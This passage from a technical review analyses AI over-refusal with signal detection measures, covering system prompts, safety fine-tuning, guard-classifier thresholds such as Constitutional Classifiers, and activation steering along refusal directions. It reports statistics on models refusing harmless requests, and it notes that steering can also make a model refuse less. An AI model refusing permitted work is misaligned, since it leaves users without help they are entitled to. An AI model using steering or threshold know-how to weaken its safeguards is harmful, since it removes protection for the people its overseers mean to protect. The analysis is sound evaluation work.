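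### Eight unsafe requests

The figures for the three proprietary models are much less reliable than those for the open ones. Each proprietary model responded to only 28 to 30 of the XSTest requests used for d′ and c, and the set shared by all 13 models had 8 unsafe and 20 safe requests. If a model refuses all 8 and answers all 20, the correction that Gupta and Tanwisuth apply to extreme rates makes H 8.5/9, or 0.944, and F 0.5/21, or 0.024. The resulting d′ is about 3.6, the highest possible on the shared set with one response per request.

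Gemini's 4.08 is possible only because Gupta and Tanwisuth combined the responses from all nine prompts in a family before calculating d′. Combining them raises the maximum to about 5.2, but nine responses to each of eight unsafe requests provide much less information than responses to 72 different requests. The open models also received HarmBench's requests, which did not count towards the proprietary models' d′. We therefore can't conclude from the published table that Gemma-4-31B (3.02) is better than Claude Opus 5.5 (2.88) at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

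Gupta and Tanwisuth left out empty responses from the proprietary models when the provider had blocked the request. For the user, a blocked request is effectively a refusal, so if the providers blocked mostly harmful requests, the published figures understate how often these products refuse them.

The main finding still holds, because the pattern is at least as clear in the ten open models on the full 850 requests.

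Gupta and Tanwisuth drew each fitted curve from a model's average d′ across prompt families, so the curves "are not empirical threshold sweeps". The equal-variance assumption fixes their shape, so they cannot show whether the prompts really move a model along such a curve. One way to check would be to plot z(H) against z(F) for all the prompts on one model. If the prompts changed only the criterion, the points would fall on a straight line with a slope of 1.

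The labels are another weak point. One human rater labelled 105 responses from the three proprietary models and agreed with the automated judge on 72 of them (68.6 per cent). Most of the disagreements concerned safe help. The rater labelled 27 responses as safe help, but the judge gave only five of them that label. It labelled 15 of the others compliance and six refusal. The rates of safe help in the table above are therefore doubtful.

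The values of d′ and c depend only on whether each response was a refusal, and the labels seem better for that distinction. The published breakdown implies that the judge and the rater disagreed on it for 10 to 14 of the 105 responses, so they agreed on about 87 to 90 per cent. But nobody checked the labels for the ten open models, which provide the strongest evidence for the finding.

### Can prompting replace safety training?

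An experiment for a Harvard course on AI alignment suggested that prompts may be a better substitute for training a model to recognise harmful requests than one would expect if they mostly change its willingness to answer. It compared a version of DeepSeek-R1 that had little safety training with RealSafe-R1-8B, a safety-trained relative. The three system prompts were a short one about being helpful, honest and harmless, a list of eight principles, and about thirty lines of rules. Each model ran with every combination of these, including none, giving eight conditions per model.

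Each condition ran three times on fresh samples from OR-Bench, with 200 toxic prompts, 150 ordinary harmless ones and 50 from the hard subset. The best system prompts brought the refusal rate on toxic requests for the model without safety training to within 5 per cent of the safety-trained model's. With them, it over-refused about half as often as the safety-trained model on the hard prompts and between a fifth and a tenth as often on the ordinary ones. The author tentatively concluded that prompting had worked better than this instance of safety training.

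The prompted model had both a lower F and a lower H, so neither operating point dominates the other. These points alone therefore don't show which model better separates harmful requests from harmless ones. But the safety-trained model refused 98 to 100 per cent of the hard harmless prompts, so it was poor at telling those prompts from harmful ones.

It is harder to say whether the safety training caused this, because DeepSeek's model was a distillation into Qwen3-8B, while RealSafe-R1-8B began as a distillation into Llama-3.1-8B. Some of the difference could come from Qwen and Llama themselves. A fair test would also run the prompts on the Llama distillation before its safety training, but the author used the Qwen one because it was easier to access. The results also varied a lot between runs, and the author did no significance tests because there were only three runs.

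Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), who created the safety-trained model, supply part of the missing comparison in *RealSafe-R1* by testing it against the model it came from. They had the full DeepSeek-R1 reason through prompts that a model should clearly refuse, instructing it to refuse if it found an obvious risk. They then discarded every response that did not refuse and trained the smaller models on the remaining 15,000. The training therefore partly built the effect of a prompt into the models' weights, which blurs the contrast between prompting and training.

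They did this with models of five sizes. The table gives the share of XSTest prompts that each model fully refused before and after training, and the d′ calculated from these shares.

| Size | F before | F after | H before | H after | d′ before | d′ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 18.0% | 72.0% | 35.5% | 85.5% | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| 7B | 8.4% | 88.8% | 35.5% | 98.0% | 1.01 | 0.84 |
| 8B | 6.8% | 35.6% | 24.5% | 87.0% | 0.80 | 1.50 |
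| 14B | 4.8% | 23.6% | 24.5% | 87.0% | 0.97 | 1.85 |
| 32B | 4.8% | 18.8% | 26.5% | 81.0% | 1.04 | 1.76 |

Safety training increased over-refusal in the 8B model from 6.8 to 35.6 per cent. Zhang and colleagues describe the increase in refusals of safe prompts as "slight", which is hard to reconcile with these figures. A likely cause of the increase is that the training data contained no harmless prompts for the model to answer. But d′ also nearly doubled, so the model's refusals separated harmful prompts from safe ones better after training. These changes are close to those that the guardrail prompt produced in Mistral's model. In the 8B model, d′ rose by 0.7 and the criterion fell by 1.5, compared with about 0.8 and about 1.5 in Mistral's.

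The same training had very different effects on models of other sizes. The 7B model ended up refusing 88.8 per cent of safe prompts, against 18.8 per cent for the 32B model, and d′ did not improve in the two smallest models. The results for one 8B model are therefore a poor guide to safety training in general, even of this kind. The course experiment is reasonable evidence that a good prompt can be better than one narrow form of safety training on one small model, but it doesn't show that a developer could leave safety training out.

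The system prompts rank differently on over-refusal from one model to another. The short prompt produced the most over-refusal in the DeepSeek model but not in GPT-4o. On the hard prompts, the principles gave the lowest over-refusal in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the rules gave the lowest in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

An explicit mention of refusal may matter more than the amount of detail around it. This would reconcile the DeepSeek result with that of Gupta and Tanwisuth, whose vague prompts led to the least refusing. The short prompt given to DeepSeek was also vague, but it included an instruction to refuse unsafe requests.

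### Prompts for models that listen

Audio models show a similar pattern. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on recordings in which someone says something that sounds harmful but the background sounds make it innocent. For example, a demand that is alarming on its own might come from a game show contestant. Over-refusal ranged from 17.8 to 66.2 per cent.

Yang and colleagues then compared three system prompts. The helpfulness prompt asked for direct and brief answers, the understanding prompt asked the model to understand the request carefully before answering, and the safety prompt set out strict ethical guidelines and told the model to refuse anything that violated them. In their main results, the safety prompt always produced the most refusals, up to 100 per cent of the harmless recordings. The understanding prompt produced more refusals than the helpfulness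 prompt in some models, and about as many or fewer in others. None of the three prompts had much effect on MiMo-Audio.

A more detailed prompt worked better. It told the model to describe the background sounds, identify the spoken request and work out the most likely intent before answering. Over-refusal fell from 43.0 to 18.0 per cent in GPT-Audio and from 43.2 to 20.6 per cent in MiMo-V2-Omni. In Gemini 3 it fell from 31.2 to 5.2 per cent, but the paper's main table lists that model's starting rate as 43.8 per cent, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

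This prompt may have improved discriminability. Over-refusal fell in every model when Yang and colleagues provided a written description of the background, which suggests that the models had been missing or ignoring the sounds. Drawing attention to those sounds could help a model tell an innocent recording from a dangerous one. But the prompt also included a question about whether the setting made the request "clearly benign", which could simply encourage a model to answer. A lower F is consistent with either explanation. The benchmark includes the same speech without its background, and repeating the test on those recordings would show whether the models still refused when they should.

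## Moving the threshold of a guard classifier

A guard classifier is a separate model that scores a request or response for harm and blocks it when the score reaches a threshold, T. A developer can add one before a chat model, after it or both, without retraining the chat model. A blocked request counts as a refusal, so a guard has its own F and H. Changing T shifts them more predictably than changing a system prompt does.

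### One set of scores, every threshold

To trace a guard's curve, a researcher runs the guard once on every harmful and harmless item in a test set and sorts the items by score. The curve starts at (0, 0), where T is above the highest score and the guard blocks nothing. Each time T falls past a score, the guard blocks one more item, which raises H by a step if the item is harmful or F by a step if it is harmless. The curve ends at (1, 1), where T is below the lowest score and the guard blocks everything. Moving T requires no new model outputs, whereas each new system prompt requires a new set of responses.

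Here is a sweep over five harmful and five harmless requests. Each row gives the rates when T equals the score in that row.

| Score | Request | F | H | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | Harmful | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| 0.91 | Harmful | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.00 |
| 0.84 | Harmless | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 0.62 | Harmful | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 0.41 | Harmful | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 0.33 | Harmless | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
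| 0.18 | Harmless | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.57 |
| 0.12 | Harmful | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.63 |
| 0.05 | Harmless | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| 0.02 | Harmless | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

At the usual T of 0.5, the guard blocks the top four requests, so F is 0.2 and H is 0.6. Lowering T to 0.4 blocks another harmful request without blocking any more harmless ones. The last harmful request scores 0.12, and a T low enough to block it also blocks two more harmless requests. The harmless request at 0.84 might be the question about killing a Python process. It scores higher than three of the harmful requests, so any T that blocks one of those three also blocks it.

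The curve depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave the curve unchanged, but the developer would also have to halve T to stay at the same point on it.

### Getting a score from a one-word verdict

Many guards are language models that print only "safe" or "unsafe", which seems to leave nothing to sweep. But a language model picks each token from a set of probabilities, and the probabilities for the first token of the verdict supply a score. Suppose a guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.27 and "safe" 0.63, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens. The score is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.63), or 0.30. The guard prints "safe" because that is the more probable word, which amounts to using a T of 0.5. A developer who reads the probabilities could set T to 0.25 and block the request. (A threshold on the probability of a chat model's own refusal token works in much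 the same way.)

In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) use the first-token probability as the score for a guard adapted to Taiwan. They fine-tuned Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard model, on about 16,000 prompts drawn mostly from Taiwanese chat logs and forum posts, 7.18 per cent of them unsafe. The new guard's F1 was 0.289 higher than Llama Guard 3's. Its false-positive rate, F, was 0.037 lower than that of the strongest competing guard, which Chu and colleagues describe as a 94.9 per cent reduction. F must therefore have been about 0.2 per cent for the new guard and 3.9 per cent for the competitor.

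Gains like these can come from a better ordering of the prompts or from lower scores. Training on a set with few unsafe examples lowers the scores, because a guard learns how common unsafe prompts are as well as what they look like. If a prompt is equally typical of safe and unsafe requests, a guard trained on a balanced set should score it 0.5, and a guard trained on a set with 7.18 per cent unsafe prompts should score it about 0.07. At a T of 0.5, the second guard would block only prompts that are at least 13 times as typical of unsafe requests as of safe ones. It would have a low F even if it ordered prompts no better than the first guard. Comparing the guards' whole curves would show whether the ordering had improved.

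Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, remove the effect of how common each label is. Their guard, LLaDA-Guard, estimates how probable the text would be if it were unsafe and how probable it would be if it were safe. The score is the difference between the logarithms:

s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

By default, the guard blocks when s is above 0. If safe and unsafe texts are equally common, the probability that a text is unsafe is 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), so s = 0 corresponds to a T of 0.5 and s = −2.2 to a T of 0.1. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, thresholding the true ratio of the two probabilities gives the highest possible H at every F. This guarantee does not apply to LLaDA-Guard because it only estimates the ratio, by hiding parts of the text and measuring how well it fills them in under each label.

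Some commercial moderation services return only a coarse rating, such as low, medium or high, or a whole number from 0 to 7. Sweeping the threshold over eight ratings gives at most seven points between the two corners of the curve, and a developer can't choose a trade-off that falls between neighboring points.

### The area under the precision-recall curve

Each value of T gives a precision and a recall. Plotting precision against recall as T falls gives the precision-recall curve. The area under this curve (AUPRC) summarises how well the guard ranks items, and does not require choosing a T. It is often calculated by averaging the precision at each harmful item's score. In the example of ten requests, this gives (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.80 + 0.625) / 5, or 0.835.

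A guard has an AUPRC of 1 if it scores every harmful item above every harmless one. Random scoring gives an AUPRC close to the share of harmful items, which is 0.5 here but would be about 0.07 on data like Chu and colleagues'. AUPRCs from two test sets are therefore comparable only if the sets contain similar shares of harmful items.

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) used AUPRC to compare 20 guards and general-purpose models in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. On general prompts, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 had an AUPRC of 0.939 in English and an average of 0.904 in the other languages. On requests to write content that breaks local cultural norms, the figures were 0.567 and 0.474. The labels may explain part of that drop, because a smaller share of these requests was probably harmful. More of them fell into a "sensitive" category, which the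 benchmark counts as safe when scoring prompts.

A developer can't use AUPRC to choose T. When Tasawong and colleagues measured F1 at different thresholds, two fine-tuned guards scored highest near T = 0.1, far below the usual 0.5. The F1 of a general-purpose model barely changed with T.

Even a perfectly calibrated guard, whose scores match the true chance of harm, usually has its best F1 at a threshold T below 0.5. Blocking one more item raises F1 only if the item's chance of being harmful is more than half the current F1. The best T is therefore half the best F1, or 0.45 for a guard whose best F1 is 0.9. A calibrated guard would do best at T = 0.1 only if its best F1 were about 0.2. The two fine-tuned guards probably rank prompts much better than that but score harmful ones too low. If so, a developer who kept T at 0.5 would let through harmful requests that the guard ranked above most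 harmless ones.

The general-purpose model's results may have changed so little because nearly all its scores were close to 0 or 1, so moving T from 0.2 to 0.8 would cross very few of them. The model still has a trade-off curve, but a developer would have to adjust T in the third or fourth decimal place to move along it.

A guard can also lead on F1 without ordering items best. Across seven benchmarks, LLaDA-Guard had the highest average F1 of the guards that Lek and colleagues compared, but not quite the highest average AUPRC. At least one rival therefore has a slightly better precision-recall curve by this measure, and might overtake LLaDA-Guard on F1 with a different T. (The area also counts thresholds that no developer would use, so it doesn't settle which guard is more useful.)

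### Which differences a new threshold could remove

Published comparisons usually test each guard at its default threshold. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) did this with about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. A guard gives no partial answers, so the share of harmful items it misses is exactly 1 − H.

The table gives the default points of three guards, with d′ and c calculated from them. The last column is a prediction, under the equal-variance assumption, of how many harmful items each guard would miss if a developer moved its threshold until F matched WildGuard's.

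| Guard | F | Misses | d′ | c | Implied misses at F = 13.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | 2.35 | −0.06 | 10.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% | 2.06 | 0.63 | 17% |
| ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% | 1.77 | 0.89 | 26% |

At its default threshold, ShieldGemma misses 39 percentage points more of the harmful items than WildGuard does. Lowering the threshold would remove about 24 of those points. The other 15 would remain because ShieldGemma is worse at separating harmful items from harmless ones. For Llama Guard 3, the gap with WildGuard would shrink from 24 points to about six. Most of each gap therefore comes from where the guards' makers set the thresholds rather than from a difference in quality.

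These predictions are based on one point per guard. Hu has released the confidence score for every item, so anyone can replace them with actual threshold sweeps. WildGuard may have had an advantage, since one of the seven benchmarks comes from the project that produced WildGuard.

Some harmful items score too low for any sensible threshold to catch. One of the benchmarks requires guards to flag descriptions of immoral acts, a broader category than most guards cover, and Hu found that several guards missed more of the harmful items that fell outside their documented coverage. If a guard scores a description of a broken promise as low as a recipe, a T low enough to block the description will also block the recipe.

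The general-purpose models differed even more. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 84.8 per cent of harmless items and missed 7.7 per cent of harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 9.8 per cent and missed 54.1 per cent. Their d′ values are about 0.4 and 1.2, so they differ in how well they separate harmful from harmless items as well as in threshold. If a developer raised Llama's threshold until it flagged only 9.8 per cent of harmless items, it would miss about 81 per cent of harmful ones. A version of the Llama model trained to reason before answering flagged 16.5 per cent of harmless items and missed 20.8 per cent of harmful ones. Its d′ is about 1.8, an improvement that moving the original model's threshold could not have produced.

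Recalibrating the scores doesn't move a guard along its curve either. Hu applied temperature scaling to the general-purpose models, which multiplies the log-odds of every score by one constant. This cut their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, but it changed neither the order of the scores nor any decision at T = 0.5. Calibration does help a developer choose T based on how bad each kind of error is. A developer who considers a missed harmful item four times as bad as a wrongly blocked harmless one can set T to 0.2, the score at which blocking an item and allowing it are equally bad on average. That works only if harmful items are as common in real use as in the data used for calibration. Half of the items in Safety-Flag are harmful, a far larger share than most products receive.

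### A threshold set on one kind of traffic

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are guards meant to keep Claude from giving detailed help with weapons that could kill large numbers of people. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained them on examples that a language model had generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. One classifier scores the user's input, and another scores the reply after every token and stops it once the score passes a threshold. Sweeping this threshold requires recording only the highest score that each reply reaches.

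Sharma and colleagues used two classifiers, each with its own threshold, and tested combinations of the two thresholds. They set limits on over-refusal and chose the pair that caught the largest number of harmful attempts within those limits. On WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, the guarded system could refuse at most 5 per cent of single-turn queries. On multi-turn queries, its refusal rate could be at most 0.5 percentage points higher than that of Claude alone, and on OR-Bench at most 5 points higher.

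The first prototype refused about 44 per cent of traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. An improved version refused about 1.74 per cent. A version that covered only chemical weapons, whose limits are given above, added 0.38 percentage points to Claude's own refusals, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Nobody labelled this traffic as harmful or harmless, so the rates include requests that the classifiers were right to block, but these should be rare enough for the rates to be close to F.

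The same chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50 per cent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 26.05 per cent of those in GPQA, which are at graduate level. The thresholds were the same for both, so the difference comes from the questions. Advanced chemistry presumably resembles the forbidden material more closely, so more of it scores above T.

Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of how many more harmful requests a guard would miss if a developer corrected this with T alone. If the guard's scores on both exams follow normal distributions with the same spread, the average GPQA question scores about 1.5 standard deviations higher than the average MMLU question. The developer would have to raise T by about 1.5 standard deviations to bring F on GPQA down to 1.5 per cent. A guard that caught 95 per cent of harmful requests at the old threshold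 would catch only about 55 per cent at the new one.

The classifiers also affect ordinary users who ask about chemistry, though much less. In 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, they blocked 3.4 per cent on top of Claude's own refusals, about nine times the 0.38 percentage points they added on general traffic. A company building a tool for chemists would greatly underestimate the added refusals if it relied on the general figure.

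Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers were a better remedy. They compared classifiers of several sizes with robustness, the share of harmful attempts caught, fixed at 20 per cent. The larger ones generally had a lower F on both exams. Because robustness was fixed, a classifier couldn't get a lower F just by blocking less, so this is a comparison of curves. They take this as evidence that errors on difficult chemistry mostly reflect limited ability, which bigger models could overcome. The evidence would be stronger at higher robustness, because the complete system refused more than 95 per cent of harmful attempts in testing, and the ranking of the classifiers can change between 20 and 95 per cent.

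Anthropic's later classifiers show the same dependence on traffic at much lower rates. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four systems. The first is the original design, which scores inputs and outputs separately. The second is an exchange classifier, which reads each reply together with the request. The third screens every exchange with a small classifier and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The fourth uses the chat model's internal activations for the screening and combines that score with the larger classifier's. The table gives each system's refusal rate on production traffic and the number of serious failures that hired testers found.

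| System | Refusals of production traffic | Serious failures | Test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Final system | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of both the original design and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1 per cent of WildChat. On production traffic, the original design refused at about three-quarters of that rate and the exchange classifier at less than two-fifths. A developer therefore can't take the correction factor between WildChat and real users from one guard and apply it to the next. The developer has to measure the rate again for each guard, as Cunningham and colleagues did by running the final system on a month of live traffic.

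They compare the final system's 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent reported in 2025. The original design in their table, which refused only 0.073 per cent, is a fairer comparison. Much of the fall since 2025 therefore seems to have come from changes other than the new design, quite possibly stricter limits on refusals when the thresholds were set.

The final system does better than the original design on both measures, but the number of failures is small. At the original design's failure rate, testers would expect about 3.7 failures in 198,000 queries and would find one or none about 12 per cent of the time. The comparison with the two-stage system is even less certain, because the final system refuses slightly more and its lower failure rate could easily be due to chance.

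In the two-stage system, the small classifier's threshold affects how much compute the guard uses more than it affects F. The small classifier passes about 10 per cent of traffic, nearly all of it harmless, to the larger classifier, which clears almost all of it. The system blocks an exchange only if both classifiers flag it, so Cunningham and colleagues could set the first threshold low without causing many needless refusals.

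### Guard and model in series

When a guard works alongside a chat model that has its own safety training, either one is enough to cause a refusal. Call the model's own rates F₀ and H₀. Among the requests that the model would answer, let f be the share of harmless ones that the guard blocks and h the share of harmful ones. The combined rates are:

F = F₀ + (1 − F₀) · f

H = H₀ + (1 − H₀) · h

With the guard and model in series, neither refusal rate can be lower than the model's own. When T is so high that the guard blocks nothing, f and h are both zero and the system is at the model's own point, (F₀, H₀). Lowering T moves the system up and to the right until it refuses everything. The guard's curve on its own starts at (0, 0) instead.

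In the WildChat chemistry conversations, Claude refused 3.6 per cent by itself, and the classifiers brought the total to 7.0 per cent. Raising the thresholds could bring that back to 3.6 per cent but no lower. A developer who wanted fewer refusals would have to change the model's own behaviour, for example with a different system prompt. If the guard is good, it may be worth starting with a more permissive model and letting the guard block the harmful requests that the model no longer refuses, since a guard can't reverse a needless refusal by the model.

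A guard's results when tested alone are a poor guide to f and h, because the model has already refused many of the obviously harmful requests and the ones left for the guard are likely to be harder to recognise. How much a guard adds depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the model.

*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026) measured five models with and without Llama Guard 3 on 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful Arabic prompts.

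| Model | F alone | F with guard | H alone | H with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 19.4% | 19.4% | 86.2% | 86.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.6% | 14.0% | 79.6% | 81.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.5% | 10.1% | 71.1% | 72.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3% | 8.8% | 69.9% | 71.5% |
| Fanar 9B | 28.8% | 5.4% | 74.7% | 82.2% |

Neither rate fell for the first four models, as the formulas require. But the guard caught only about 3 to 10 per cent of the harmful prompts that these models had answered. With Llama 3, the system refused about 26 more harmful prompts and about 370 more harmless ones. With the smaller Qwen model, it refused about 21 more harmful prompts and about 57 more harmless ones.

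Meta doesn't list Arabic among the languages that Llama Guard 3 supports, so the guard may be bad at ranking Arabic prompts by harmfulness. Its default threshold may also be too high for them, as it seems to have been for the two guards that did best near T = 0.1 in Southeast Asian languages. Testing each model at one setting can't distinguish between these explanations, but sweeping the threshold across the guard's scores could.

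Fanar's over-refusal rate fell from 28.8 to 5.4 per cent when the guard was added, which is impossible if the guard only adds refusals to the same responses. The test used more than 10,000 harmless prompts, so the drop can't be chance. The same problem appears after Zbib and colleagues fine-tuned the models to refuse more harmful prompts, when adding the guard lowered H in four of the five models, in one case from 92.8 to 82.4 per cent.

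Zbib and colleagues don't explain how they attached the guard. They may have generated new responses for the guarded runs under different settings, or the judge may not have classified the guard's blocking message as a refusal. They conclude that a guard's effect depends on the model and its stage of training, which may be true, but the results that vary most are ones that a guard in series could not have produced.

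## Steering along eleven refusal directions at rising strength

A guard classifier can only add refusals to those the chat model already makes. Activation steering changes the chat model's own behaviour during generation, without retraining. It requires access to the model's internals, so outside developers can use it on open-weight models but not on models they can reach only through a company's interface.

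### What steering adds

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use to choose the next token. Requests that call for refusal produce somewhat different activations from harmless ones. The simplest way to capture this difference is to average the activations for a set of each kind of request and subtract one average from the other. Dividing the result by its length gives a direction, r, of length 1.

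Suppose a model had only two activations, with averages of (5, 2) for requests it should refuse and (2, −2) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so r is (0.6, 0.8). To steer the model, a developer replaces the activations x with

x′ = x + αr

where α is the steering strength. With α = 10, activations of (1, 1) become (7, 9). A request's position along r is the sum of its activations multiplied by the matching entries of r, and it rises from 1.4 to 11.4. Because r has a length of 1, every request moves along it by exactly α. People can also use such directions to make a model refuse less.

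If a model refused whenever the position along r exceeded a threshold t, adding α would have the same effect as lowering t by α. Steering would then change the refusal criterion but not d′, as moving a guard's threshold does. Real models are more complicated because the layers after the edit respond to more than r.

### Eleven directions from four datasets

Models refuse for different reasons, and one direction may not cover them all. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated eleven refusal directions from four datasets. Six come from requests that raise safety or policy concerns, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two come from requests beyond a text model's abilities, two from requests too incomplete or ambiguous to answer, and one from the XSTest dataset. Each direction is based on about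 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 harmless ones.

The directions differ considerably. Cosine similarity is 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for directions at right angles. In Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, it was 0.92 between the crime and hate-speech directions, 0.47 between the advice and incomplete-request directions, and −0.06 between the incomplete-request and XSTest directions. Directions from separate samples of the same kind of prompt had average similarities of about 0.96 or more, so sampling noise doesn't explain these gaps.

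Joad and colleagues steered three models (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B) and measured the results on 200 test prompts. A classifier from the WildGuard project labelled each response as a refusal or not. In their main results for Gemma, all eleven directions gave nearly the same rates at α = 100, with H between 98 and 100 per cent and F between 88 and 100 per cent. Any control that makes a model refuse almost everything will push both rates this high, so we can learn little from the agreement at α = 100 about how H and F changed as α rose.

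The appendix gives the results at lower strengths. Here are two contrasting directions on Gemma.

| α | Advice: F | Advice: H | Incomplete requests: F | Incomplete requests: H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29% | 94% | 20% | 94% |
| 30 | 82% | 98% | 38% | 92% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% | 47% | 94% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 88% | 98% |

At α = 30, steering along the advice direction caused more than twice as much over-refusal as steering along the incomplete-request direction. But a developer can choose a different strength for each direction, so the fair comparison is H at the same F. Seven of the eleven directions have a point where F is between 60 and 71 per cent, four at α = 30 and three at α = 60. H at those points is between 95 and 100 per cent, a difference of at most five of the 100 harmful prompts tested. The directions therefore seem to move Gemma along much the same curve, but need different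 strengths to reach the same point on it.

The evidence for a shared curve is weaker than it looks. H was already at least 89 per cent at the lowest published strength, so the curves could differ by at most 11 percentage points in H.

A single refusal direction inside the model would explain a shared curve. Steering along another direction with strength α would then move requests along the refusal direction by α times the cosine similarity between the two. If the advice direction were the only one that mattered, steering with α = 60 along the incomplete-request direction would act like steering with α = 28 along the advice direction. F should then be close to 82 per cent, but it was 47 per cent. The calculation works better at α = 100, where it predicts an F between 82 and 100 per cent and the measured value was 88. The advice direction may not be the best candidate, but this rough check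 fits Joad and colleagues' view that refusal involves more than one direction.

The extra steering also had little benefit. Raising α from 10 to 60 along the incomplete-request direction caused 27 more needless refusals per 100 harmless prompts and no net increase in refusals of harmful ones. Joad and colleagues say they chose the smallest strength at which the model refused at least 90 per cent of harmful prompts and over-refusal stayed under a limit. Ten of the eleven directions had already reached 90 per cent at α = 10, with F no higher than 29 per cent, so it is unclear why the main results use α = 100.

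### A test set that starts in the middle

The 200 test prompts came in four equal pools: harmful prompts that the unsteered model refused, harmful prompts that it answered, harmless prompts that it refused and harmless prompts that it answered. An unsteered model tested again should therefore start at F = 50 per cent and H = 50 per cent, where d′ is zero, however well it tells harmful from harmless requests. This design makes changes easy to see, because both refusal rates have room to rise or fall, but it can't show the model's ordinary discriminability.

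It also distorts the downside of steering. For example, a model might normally refuse 95 per cent of harmful requests and 5 per cent of harmless ones. Steering might preserve those refusals and also make the model refuse half of the requests of each kind that it used to answer.

| | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| H on the balanced test set | 50% | 75% |
| F on the balanced test set | 50% | 75% |
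| H on ordinary requests | 95% | 97.5% |
| F on ordinary requests | 5% | 52.5% |

The edit raises H and F equally on the balanced set, but on ordinary requests it adds 2.5 points to H and 47.5 points to F. Anyone with the refusal rate for each of the four pools could correct this distortion by weighting each pool by how common it normally is.

Joad and colleagues report that the gap between H and F is widest at intermediate strengths. If both rates start at 50 per cent and end near 100, steering can be selective only if the gap widens and then closes. On Llama, the gap for the inappropriate-topics direction rose from 18 points without steering to 30 at α = 1, then fell to 1 at α = 2.5. Nine of the eleven directions had a wider gap at α = 1 than without steering, though mostly by less than 10 points. Moderate steering may therefore make Llama's refusals slightly more selective.

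The published figures for Gemma are harder to interpret. At α = 10, F was between 20 and 29 per cent for every direction. If F started at 50 per cent, as supposed, it fell by 20 points or more while the edit pushed the model towards refusing, and the paper doesn't explain why. Llama's measured starting point also differed from the expected one, at F = 26 per cent and H = 44 per cent. Perhaps the models didn't repeat the responses that had been used to sort the prompts into pools.

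If unsteered Gemma started near F = 20 per cent and H = 94 per cent on these prompts, the gap between H and F was widest with no steering, and every increase in strength made the model worse at separating harmful from harmless prompts. Measuring F and H at α = 0 would show whether it did start there.

### The same rate of refusal, different reasons

The directions differ more in how the steered model refuses than in how often. Joad and colleagues asked Gemma how to steal money from an old lady. With the incomplete-request direction, it replied that it didn't understand and asked for more context. With the unsupported-request direction, it explained that it was a text-based AI without a body. With the advice direction, it mentioned illegality and added that it wasn't a lawyer.

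These differences might have come from the topics of the prompts behind each direction. To check, Joad and colleagues had a language model rewrite the prompts to invite a different kind of refusal while keeping their subject, then recalculated the direction. After they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, 26 of Gemma's 50 responses to harmful prompts cited its limitations, up from 6 without steering. Three rewrites that went the other way increased safety-based refusals by 4 to 7 responses. The other two had no measurable effect, so the directions seem to only partly capture the reason for refusing.

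The kind of refusal affects users even when F stays the same. Someone who gets a needless request for context can supply it and carry on, but a lecture about the law gives them no way to continue. The kind of refusal may also affect F itself. In a check on 450 XSTest responses, WildGuard's classifier matched the human labels on 96.3 per cent of the responses where all three annotators agreed. Where the annotators were divided, it labelled some clarifying questions as refusals, including a reply that asked what food a friend liked before recommending a restaurant. Gupta and Tanwisuth's judge would have put that reply in a separate category and left it out of F. Some of the over-refusal along the incomplete-request direction may therefore consist of clarifying questions.

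Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find out why different directions have such similar effects. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each direction, they listed the 1,000 features most associated with refusal, out of 16,384. At the layer where they steered Gemma, the lists for advice and incomplete requests shared 852 features. They propose that all the directions share a small core of refusal features, while a larger number of features, each important for only one or a few directions, reflect particular styles or subjects of refusal. However, a list of 1,000 is long given that they needed only ten features to steer the model.

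Steering with those ten features also mostly raised H and F together, with one striking exception. On Llama, steering at one strength with the features for help with crimes made the model refuse 98 per cent of harmless prompts but only 55 per cent of harmful ones. That point is far below the diagonal, meaning that the model separated the prompts worse than random refusal would. The finding that every refusal direction gives nearly the same trade-off therefore holds better for directions calculated from averages than for those built from features.

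### Refusals rose and accuracy fell

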